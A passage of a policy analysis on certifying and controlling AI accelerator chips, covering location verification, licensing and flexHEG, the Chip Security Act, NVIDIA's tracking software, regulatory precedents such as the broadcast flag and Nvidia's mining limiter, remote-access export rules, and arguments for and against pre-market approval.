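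### Licences, meters and flexHEG

Offline licensing would limit what an owner can do with a chip, whereas location verification only reports on it. A regulator or manufacturer would sign a digital licence that let one particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. The chip would check the signature and stop or slow down when the licence ran out. The owner could load the next licence from a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection. A smuggled chip would keep working only until its licence expired.

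Parts of the technology for these controls already exist commercially. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with some features locked until the customer buys a licence. In 2024 James Petrie, a compute security researcher, published a design for offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had certain common security features, and public documents suggested that the H100 had them. Petrie accepted that someone with physical access could defeat this version, but thought it might be expensive to do so reliably on thousands of chips.

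Usage metering is less ready, and Ansari rated it as still needing research. Each chip would periodically sign a count of its operations, and a regulator could add up the counts across an owner's chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s training a model for a month, each meter would show about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, for a total of about 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold. However, the same chips might reach a similar total by answering customers' questions all month. A simple count would therefore show only that a large training run was possible, and the regulator would need other evidence that one had happened.

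The most ambitious proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie and three colleagues set out in 2025. It would place a second processor beside the accelerator to monitor it and enforce rules the parties had agreed on. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The design would be open for anyone to inspect, and updates could change the rules. For instance, two rival governments could agree to limit the size of training runs, and the second processor could check each run without showing the model to either.

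Petrie and colleagues call flexHEG technically challenging, and no major chipmaker appears to sell anything like it. A location check needs only a key and suitable firmware, but flexHEG needs a new processor, a new enclosure and software that can detect a training run. It would also be the hardest of these features to certify, because a laboratory would have to evaluate both its security and whether its rules worked as intended.

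### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to put such a requirement into law is the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025. The bill would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It would also have required licensed exporters to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

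The 2025 text would also have required the Secretary to study features for verifying a chip's workload and for changing the functionality of illegally obtained chips, which could presumably include disabling them. If the Secretary judged any of these features appropriate, exporters would have had to fit those as well.

The bill soon became more flexible. A July 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), counted audits and certifications as security mechanisms. An August version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, allowed a year to comply but still required location verification before export.

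On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, said it had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback, as quoted in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

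The committee's version of the bill no longer depended on tracking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists the possible mechanisms as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The office estimated that the Commerce Department would need ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would have to finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress, which would leave little time to examine the mechanisms.

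In July the Act was likely to be added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By November that version included it, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve including it in the final package. Eastland reports that the Act had undergone "minimal changes". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

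#### What the latest text requires

Congressional leaders had not released the final wording by 4 December. The best guide is probably an amendment Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), although the Senate's wording may differ. The table compares that amendment with the original.

| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
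| What must be in place | Location verification fitted to the product | Any mechanism that the Secretary accepts, including audits |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Specific exclusions | None | Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, CPUs and network switch chips |
| Further features, if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional |
| Waiver to protect US competitiveness | None | Yes, under strict conditions |
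| Laboratory test | None | None |

Under the June text, a chip may not need any new features. The exporter needs a "chip security mechanism", but regular inspections or stock counts at the customer's site meet the definition, as does a landmark server. Regular statements from a company with American headquarters that it still has all its chips also qualify, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them. An American cloud company could therefore probably fill a data centre in Malaysia with unmodified chips and send the Commerce Department a periodic statement that none were missing.

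Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December that under the measure, any chip leaving the United States would have a tag showing which country it went to. That description fits the 2025 text better than the June text.

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a mechanism suffices, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and any mechanism not on the list must establish this with "significant confidence". The text does not specify a distance, an error rate or a number of inspections for either phrase. The scheme is closer to an export licence than to a product certificate in that the Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies. The same model of chip could therefore need a location check in one country and an annual inspection in another.

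The June text does not require anyone to test a mechanism before export, and gives no role to a laboratory or certification body. The Secretary must study how easily people could tamper with possible improvements and how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale, but this research into methods would not show that the feature works on a particular model. American rules would then require a laboratory to measure the speed of an H200 bound for China but not to check its location feature. A faulty feature could be worse than none, because officials might stop looking for a chip that seemed to be in the right place. The Secretary could perhaps add a test in the regulations.

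The text also says that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or any location feature that needs physical changes to hardware. This does not fully bar the Secretary from requiring them, because another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The requirement does not apply to chips in the United States, and a foundry has to comply only if it also designs the chips.

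#### NVIDIA's own tracking software

NVIDIA's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, might already satisfy the June text. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require some foreign customers to run the software, namely "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits.

According to TecnoAndroid, an open-source program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to a service that NVIDIA runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays to estimate location, though NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit or when the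 requirement will start.

The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to only about 5% of the two million H200s that CNAS estimated NVIDIA had sold. Including other models would make the percentage even lower.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, complained that chip tracking is untested and possibly infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation. A sponsor's memory of a conversation is limited evidence, but Fleet Intelligence suggests that he is right,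 at least about location tracking.

Critics also said that 180 days was far too short, because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two or three years. Petrie replied that NVIDIA's own documents showed the necessary key was already in its processors. The June text largely removes this objection, since it allows a year and accepts methods that don't change the hardware.

#### Kill switches and backdoors

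NVIDIA's main argument is that control features could make chips less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. If someone other than the owner can control a chip, an attacker may find a way to do the same. Reber compared such features to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for officials that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people bought it. Reber did not object to features that owners choose to use, such as tools for finding a lost phone.

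This is a strong argument against offline licensing. Whoever stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and a mistake by the licensing office could shut down working data centres, including some that run hospital systems. The argument is much weaker against a location check, which only makes the chip sign a random number. Transformer notes that the check requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor and does not expose the customer's data. But customers still have to trust that the firmware does nothing else, and few could check.

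#### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The US government had said weeks earlier that it would allow sales to resume. The Chinese agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency did not publish evidence of one.

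The Chinese concern was still reasonable. The Chip Security Act had not passed, but a foreign buyer could see that influential Americans wanted the US government to have control over exported chips. The FCC reasons in much the same way about HiSilicon's components.

This creates a conflict for certification, because a chip without location verification might fail an American test, while a chip with it might fail a Chinese security review. Licensed sales of the H200 would raise the problem directly, since the June text applies to exports to any foreign country, including China.

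NVIDIA could avoid the conflict by making two versions of a chip, but the January 2026 export rule doesn't allow versions sold only in China. An audit would leave the hardware the same everywhere, though Beijing would have to let inspectors into Chinese data centres. An open design such as flexHEG might help because both governments could examine it. They would still have to trust that each manufactured chip matched the design.

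#### Driving buyers away

In the Townhall opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman says he was wrong to vote for the 1998 law that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. He warns that AI customers could likewise turn to products without American parts, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

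The satellite example is a fair warning, but buyers can switch suppliers only if they have a good alternative. In 2025 Transformer judged that Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale. Huawei's growth weakens that argument, although the shipments in question were all within China. An annual stock count is also much less burdensome than missile export rules.

To limit the damage, the bill lets the Secretary waive its requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions hold. The Secretary must also tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser controls. A customer in the Gulf might well accept a location check in return for a faster licence. Governments that oppose American controls altogether will be harder to persuade. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply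 chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction to the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill.

### Scanners, televisions and copy protection

The United States has tried several times to control what electronic devices can do, as it did with digital recorders under the Audio Home Recording Act. Three other attempts are relevant to AI chips.

#### Scanner radios

In the early 1990s, anyone with a scanner, a radio that searches many frequencies, could listen to mobile phone calls, because the networks sent them unencrypted. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to refuse authorisation to any scanner that could receive the mobile phone bands or that users could readily alter to receive them. Scanners already needed FCC authorisation, so the FCC could add the requirement to an existing procedure.

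A laboratory could easily test for this by tuning the scanner and transmitting a signal in the forbidden bands. In 1999 the FCC made the rule stricter by requiring manufacturers to make the tuning circuits hard to reach and scanners to weaken mobile phone signals by at least 38 decibels, a factor of about 6,300 in power.

The ban did not cover scanners people already owned. In December 1996 a couple in Florida used a scanner to record a conference call between Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, and other Republican leaders. The change to encrypted digital networks eventually did the most to protect callers. A rule for AI chips would have a similar gap, since chips sold before it took effect could lack the new feature. Compliance would also be harder to test, because a laboratory can measure whether a radio receives a signal much more easily than whether a location feature will resist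 a determined owner for years.

#### The broadcast flag

In 2003 the FCC required digital television receivers made from July 2005 to comply with a "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that instructed the receiver to stop people from redistributing a programme over the internet. Manufacturers could use only protection technologies that the FCC had approved, and in 2004 it approved 13. This rule was closer to certifying a control feature than the Chip Security Act is, because the FCC had to judge specific technologies before products containing them went on sale.

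Librarians and consumer groups sued, and in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule about two months before it was due to take effect. The judges held that the Communications Act gave the FCC power over receivers only while they were sending or receiving a signal. The flag controlled what a receiver did with a programme after the broadcast was complete, so the FCC had no authority to require it.

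An AI chip does almost all its work without broadcasting or receiving anything. If the FCC used its general powers to order manufacturers to fit a usage meter, it would probably lose in court for the same reason, even though the chip's radio emissions already have to meet FCC limits. Congress would have to pass a law. The Chip Security Act avoids this problem by giving the job to the Commerce Department under export law.

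#### The 2002 copy protection bill

In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill to ban the sale of any "digital media device" unless it had copy protection that met a federal standard. The definition covered hardware and software that could reproduce, display or retrieve copyrighted works in digital form, which meant nearly every computer. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on the standard, and if they failed, the FCC would have set one.

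Film studios supported the bill. Computer companies fought it, objecting that the government would be designing their products and that every buyer of a general-purpose machine would pay for a feature that served Hollywood. The bill never reached a vote. A rule requiring control features in every fast processor would probably meet similar opposition. The Chip Security Act has met less resistance in Congress, perhaps partly because it leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors, and lets a company send an inspector instead of changing its chips.

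## Changes made after the certificate is issued

A certificate describes the unit that a laboratory tested, with the software it was running at the time. Over the years an accelerator may be in use, someone may install new firmware, connect the chip to thousands of others, sell it, or rent it to a customer in another country. Certification law handles changes to the device itself quite well, but it does little to address changes in who owns the device, who uses it, or what it is connected to.

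| What changes | What certification law can do |
|---|---|
| Firmware or drivers | Require a new review if the change affects something the certificate covers |
| Number of chips joined together | Very little, unless the rule also covers the finished installation |
| Owner | Keep a company responsible for the design, but not control who buys the hardware |
| Person renting the chip remotely | Nothing |

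### When a change needs new approval

The FCC's rules for equipment that needs certification, such as routers, depend on how a change affects the figures the manufacturer reported. eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* lists three classes of change that do not need a new certificate.

A Class I change makes none of the reported figures worse and needs no paperwork. A Class II change makes a figure worse but keeps it within the limit. For a Class II change, the manufacturer must submit new test results and may not sell the modified version until it is told that the change is acceptable. Suppose the limit on stray emissions is 100 microvolts per metre and the manufacturer reported 60. A new component that lowers the figure to 55 is a Class I change, and one that raises it to 80 is a Class II change. If the component raised it to 110, the manufacturer could not sell the modified version.

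Class III is for software-defined radios, in which software controls the frequency, power or type of signal. Before the FCC created this class in 2001, a manufacturer that changed any of these had to apply and wait for a new approval, according to the Federal Register's *Software Defined Radios* (2001). The manufacturer can now keep its certificate, but it must submit test results and wait for an answer before loading the new software into any device. Software that doesn't affect emissions needs no filing, and anyone may install it.

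A regulator of AI chips could copy most of this. Only firmware that raised the maximum clock rate, enabled spare compute units or altered a location check would need a review. Even a small change could need one, since raising the clock rate by eight megahertz would put AMD's MI325X over the January 2026 export limit.

The company that holds the certificate is responsible for the device. If someone else modifies it without that company's authority, the person who did the work becomes responsible instead, according to eCFR's *Responsible party*. FindLaw's *Responsible party* says that person must get a new authorisation or attach a label that begins "This product has been modified by" and gives their name and contact details. Similar rules apply to equipment on the declaration route, so a data-centre operator that rebuilt its servers with different power supplies would probably become responsible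 for the servers' emissions.

This is a sensible way to assign blame, but the FCC first has to find out about the modification. Neighbours may complain about a badly modified radio, but an accelerator that has become 10% faster is unlikely to prompt complaints.

FCC certificates last indefinitely unless someone withdraws or revokes them. In July 2026 the FCC asked whether they should expire, perhaps after ten years, and whether expiry should bar use of the equipment or only its sale. A ten-year limit on sales would hardly affect accelerators, because their makers replace each model long before then.

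### Security updates for barred routers and drones

In October 2025 the FCC prohibited all three classes of change for equipment on the Covered List. The ban made sense for companies such as Huawei, which might otherwise have altered products that they could no longer get approved. But in December the FCC began adding whole classes of foreign-made goods to the list, including models it had already authorised. A foreign-made router bought in 2024 became covered equipment on 23 March 2026, and under the October ban its manufacturer would have had to stop updating it.

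The FCC waived the rule for routers the same day. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) explains that the prohibition would have blocked even updates that fix security flaws, because these can count as Class I changes. Drones got a similar waiver in January, a month after they were added to the list.

Both waivers were due to expire in early 2027. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended them to at least 1 January 2029 and added Class II software changes, for which manufacturers must still submit test results. The same problem came up again on 28 July, when the FCC listed power inverters and advanced robots. The FCC issued a third waiver that day in a notice also titled *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). It has proposed making the exemption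 permanent.

These waivers cover only software, so a manufacturer that ran short of a part still could not use a substitute. On 11 May 2026, AT&T asked the FCC to allow substitute parts in routers, and the FCC agreed four days later. The FCC's *AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) lets the company's suppliers replace memory modules and substrate materials for one year. AT&T had promised that the changes would not improve the routers or replace American parts with foreign ones.

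The FCC considers foreign-made routers an unacceptable risk, yet it allows their makers to update the ones in American homes until 2029. This is reasonable because a router with a known flaw is an easy target for any attacker, while a malicious update from the manufacturer is only a possibility. However, a Class I update needs no filing, so nobody has to check that it does only what the manufacturer claims.

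The agency is stricter with the companies it lists by name. Since its July order, a listed company must apply for full certification before making any change to any of its equipment. The order also treats a change of factory as a modification. A manufacturer whose drone was certified as American-made cannot move production abroad under the same certificate, presumably even if the drone itself does not change.

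An accelerator's firmware needs security updates, and known flaws would go unfixed if the certificate prohibited changes to it. But if the certificate allowed every update, the manufacturer could later remove a feature that the laboratory had tested.

### The dispute over router firmware

In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers of 5-gigahertz Wi-Fi equipment to stop users from changing the radio settings beyond the approved limits. Some wireless equipment had been interfering with weather radars near airports. In its March 2015 guidance, the agency asked applicants how they prevented people from installing other firmware, and mentioned DD-WRT, a free replacement for the software that comes with a router.

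People who used such software objected strongly. They installed it to add functions, do research or fix security flaws that manufacturers had not fixed, and most did not want to exceed the power limits. In November 2015 the FCC revised its guidance and said it was concerned only with the radio settings.

The narrower wording did not solve the problem, because in many cheap routers the same firmware controlled the radio and everything else. The easiest way for a manufacturer to protect the radio settings was to block all outside firmware, as TP-Link, a large router maker, did in early 2016.

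The FCC was also investigating TP-Link because users of some of its routers could exceed the power limit in another band, at 2.4 gigahertz, by changing a country setting. In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay a $200,000 penalty and to work with open-source developers and chipmakers on ways to allow other firmware on its routers while still protecting the radio settings.

A rule that protected one setting on an AI chip could lead a manufacturer to lock all of the chip's low-level software, because that might be the cheapest way to comply. Researchers and cloud companies, who sometimes need to replace or inspect that software, would then be unable to. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a separate controller for the certified settings, or by having the laboratory check that owners can still install other software. Either would add to the cost of the chip or the test.

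The router dispute could also return. In July 2026 the FCC proposed restricting marketing that promotes a user's ability to modify a device to operate outside its authorised limits, and asked whether such a rule would be compatible with constitutional free speech protections.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to control how customers used its graphics cards after sale. Gamers were struggling to buy the cards, partly because people were using large numbers of them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for doing calculations. On 18 February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It also announced a separate line of processors for miners.

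Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and its driver worked together to prevent anyone from removing the limit. But in mid-March it released a test driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver and said it had included internal code by mistake, but people had already downloaded copies.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to new versions of several faster cards. Independent programmers recovered part of the lost speed that year, and in May 2022 a mining software company released a version of its program that restored all of it. The limiter stopped mattering in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

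The case shows that a manufacturer can accidentally undo a control feature after a product goes on sale. A laboratory that had tested the card in February would probably have certified the limiter correctly, but its certificate would have been out of date within a month. Under a rule like the FCC's for software-defined radios, Nvidia would have had to submit the new driver for testing first, and a laboratory could have found the mistake by running a mining program. But graphics drivers come out so often that reviewing every one would be slow, which would delay the ones that fix security flaws.

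A legal mandate would not necessarily fail in the same way. Nvidia had no legal duty to keep the limiter working, faced no fine when it failed, and earned money from every card it sold to a miner. A company that risked losing its certificate would probably check its drivers more carefully. The limiter's task was also harder than a location check, because it had to recognise one type of calculation among many.

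Other differences make the case look too optimistic. Nvidia faced miners who wanted a profit, while a government that wanted AI chips for military use could spend far more on defeating a limit. The limiter also made mining less profitable on many cards for over a year, which may have helped gamers, but the same result would be poor for a rule meant to prevent even one dangerous use.

### Small chips in a large cluster

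Suppose a rule requires certification for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. A supplier sells a gaming card with a TPP of 4,000, which needs no certificate. A company buys 5,000 of them, installs them in one building and connects them:

5,000 × 4,000 = 20,000,000 TPP.

The cluster has more than 4,000 times the computing power at which a single chip would need a certificate, and about as much as 1,260 H100s. If the cards reach their full TPP at 16-bit precision, they can perform 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the company could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in

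10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or a little under eight months. Gaming cards usually have slow connections to each other, so the true speed might well be half that and the run might take 15 months. This is a real disadvantage, but a determined developer could live with it.

Lowering the threshold makes evasion more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If the largest uncertified card had a TPP of 2,000, the company would need 10,000 cards, use more cables and electricity, and lose more time to communication between cards. The lower threshold would also bring many more gaming cards into the certification system.

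Product approval is poorly suited to controlling the size of a computing cluster, because a server's approval does not limit how many servers the customer may connect. The European rules for fixed installations come closest to doing this, since they make someone responsible for the whole assembly at its final site. A regulator could similarly require data-centre operators to register once their total computing power passed a certain level. Because that rule would apply to sites, it would work whether or not anyone had certified the chips.

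### A new owner

An FCC authorisation stays valid when someone sells a used server, and the seller does not have to tell the agency. The FCC's rules on changes of ownership mainly cover a company buying or merging with the one responsible for a product, and the new company then takes over that responsibility. The agency can still find the company responsible for the design, but it does not learn who has the hardware.

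Export law regulates some resales. Since 19 November 2026, sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, has generally required an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries present a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports. If an American cloud company in Malaysia sold its servers to a Malaysian company, the sale would probably need a licence, even if the servers stayed in the same room.

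### Chips rented from another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could apparently rent one in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules because the provider sent nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a subsequent rise in demand in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

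The new rule's limit of 12 million TPP applies to computing power that a data centre provides to companies from certain countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. The limit still applies after delivery because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that such a change counts as a transfer even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator.

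Suppose a data centre in Japan has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Each has a TPP of 15,832, so the customer gets about 7.9 million, which is below the limit. Six months later it rents 300 more:

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP.

The operator now needs a licence to provide the extra chips, although nobody has moved, modified or sold one. No test at the time of sale could have predicted this, because the customer might not have existed then.

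An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two sites that work together as one pool of computing power. It is less clear whether an operator has to add up what it provides to several unrelated Chinese customers. The rule also covers some indirect access, so an operator may need a licence if it knows that a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a Chinese company.

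Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) defines the total as the sum for all covered chips, so the 5,000 gaming cards in the earlier example would probably add nothing to it.

BIS relies on paperwork to find out about a change of use. Anyone who supplies the chips without a licence must tell the recipient that it may need one later and keep a record of that notice. BIS does not require anyone to meter or inspect the machines.

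The exemption for commercial recommender systems relies heavily on trust. An exempt system may not generate new text, images or software, so an online shop that used the same chips at night to train a chatbot would lose the exemption. The data centre's operator might not notice, because cloud operators often cannot see what their customers are running.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP.

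BIS also maintains that some of these arrangements were already illegal under a rule it issued in 2023, which it says covered chips exported for a data centre if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of the computing power remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable, which seems fair given BIS's earlier advice about computing services.

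BIS may not have the legal authority for all of the new rule. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A challenger could ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power. BIS can reply that it is regulating the transfer of chips, which Congress has clearly allowed it to do. A court would have to decide whether an operator has "transferred" a chip that stayed in its rack.

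## The case for certification and the alternatives to it

A government that banned the sale of uncertified accelerators would have to justify acting before any harm had occurred. It would also have to justify regulating the chip instead of the person using it, which is harder.

### Rules before harm, or liability after it

Governments can make companies follow safety rules, or they can let victims sue after they are harmed. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

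Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns most of this into a simple model. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × h.

A company that faces only lawsuits minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's total assets, since it cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $1 billion could cause $20 billion of harm, and its victims have an even chance of suing. It has reason to take only as much care as if the harm were $500 million, one-fortieth of the true figure.

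A safety rule does not depend on lawsuits, but a regulator who can't tell risky companies from safe ones must set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, the best standard suits a company of average risk, so safe companies spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Rules therefore work better than liability when victims rarely sue, when companies can't pay, or when companies all pose similar risks. Using both is often best, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to exceed the minimum, so the rule can be less strict.

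Lawsuits look like a weak alternative to certifying AI chips. A finished AI model normally contains no record of the chips that trained it, and a chipmaker could argue in court that the chips' owner chose the software. NVIDIA could pay for a great deal of harm, but Transformer reports that the shell companies that smuggle its chips disappear. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable AI models, says that the worst harms could bankrupt the company responsible.

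It is less clear whether chipmakers or governments know more about the risks. A chipmaker knows far more than any regulator about its circuits and firmware, while a government with intelligence agencies may know more about smugglers and spies. Neither knows at the time of sale what the buyer will do with the hardware.

Chip certification has the most trouble meeting the requirement that risks be similar. One emissions limit suits all owners of a computer, but identical H100s can pose very different risks depending on how they are used, so any single standard will be too strict for some owners or too lax for others. A firmware flaw is more like radio interference, because every unit has it. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports a uniform rule about chip security reasonably well, but a uniform rule about use much less well. A government could better apply rules about use to developers and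 data-centre operators.

### What approval regulation needs

*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme where a firm cannot market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. US approval of new drugs is the best-known example. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered the idea for advanced AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). As quoted in *Certified Safe*, they argue that a regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set itself, which gives the firm a reason to do more testing.

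More testing helps only if it measures the danger. In 1937 an American company tested a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. A laboratory could likewise certify an accelerator's speed very precisely and miss the danger it poses.

Regulators also need to know which harms to look for. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that drug-style approval works best for finished AI applications, because officials can check whether a product does a particular job safely. The institute thinks it may be impossible to list in advance every possible harm from the general models underlying those applications. Such a list would be even harder to write for chips, which are one step further from the harm than models are.

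Carpenter and Ezell warned that the number of AI firms might be "so large as to defy manageability", but only a few companies design leading accelerators, so a chip regulator would have fewer applicants to handle.

An approval system must also balance wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals. If officials fear a hidden circuit, caution makes sense, because a wrongful approval could compromise every government computer that contains the chip, while a wrongful refusal sends buyers to another supplier, if there is one. If officials fear misuse, this comparison does not help, because a certificate covers a type of chip and misuse involves particular units. Someone will probably misuse a few units of any popular accelerator, while most of the others do ordinary work. Refusing to certify the type would penalise all its buyers, and certifying it would not prevent the misuse.

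A wrongful approval is hard to reverse. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's power to act falls significantly once a drug is on the market. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same weakness in the FDA's oversight of medical devices that use AI, where officials rely largely on manufacturers to report problems after approval.

### The practical case for certifying chips

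Accelerators are much easier to control than software. Anyone can copy a model in minutes, but a chip is a physical object that officials can count, and it usually comes from TSMC's factories. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90% as of 2023.

The same analysis shows that having few manufacturers does little to control where chips go. It cites estimates that more than a million of NVIDIA's deliberately weakened chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022. A certificate could have described each of those chips correctly without affecting where it went.

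Supporters of certification can also point to the power to block sales. The AI Now Institute calls pre-market approval potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, since a large technology company can treat a fine as an ordinary expense but earns nothing from a product it is barred from selling. This is a good argument for certification, but only for properties a laboratory can verify before sale, such as secure firmware or a working location check.

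Computers have also been subject to emissions rules for decades, so requiring a test before sale would not be radical. But the FCC never required prior approval for servers, and in 1996 it stopped requiring it for home computers, a change it expected to save industry about $250 million a year. The precedent supports cheap tests for a measurable harm, where suppliers do most of the testing.

Aviation may be a better model for a dangerous machine with many uses. American regulators certify each type of aircraft, but they also license pilots and airlines, because a sound aircraft can still crash if it is operated badly. A chip certificate could likewise be useful as one of several approvals. *Certified Safe* bases its process mainly on aircraft certification and proposes that regulators certify data centres as well as models.

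### The case against, with replies

#### Software and scale

CSIS argues that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it, because a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Software also changes what a given chip can do. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall to one sixty-fourth in four years, so the same certified chips could train a far more capable model.

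A supporter of certification could reply that the certificate does not need to predict how a chip will be used if it guarantees a feature that provides evidence later. This is a fair answer for smuggling, because a location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but a weak one for dangerous training, because no chipmaker yet sells a feature that can reliably recognise it.

#### Delay

*Certified Safe* cites a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A buyer who had to wait six months for a new accelerator would meanwhile get about 16% less computing power for the same money. If the wait were about 29 months, which is probably how long the H100's cryptography certificate took, the buyer would get 57% less.

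Review times can fall with experience. The FDA's median time to review a new drug went from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency approved many more drugs. A chip regulator could also start its review while the company was designing the product. But an 11-month review would still take up much of an accelerator's commercial life.

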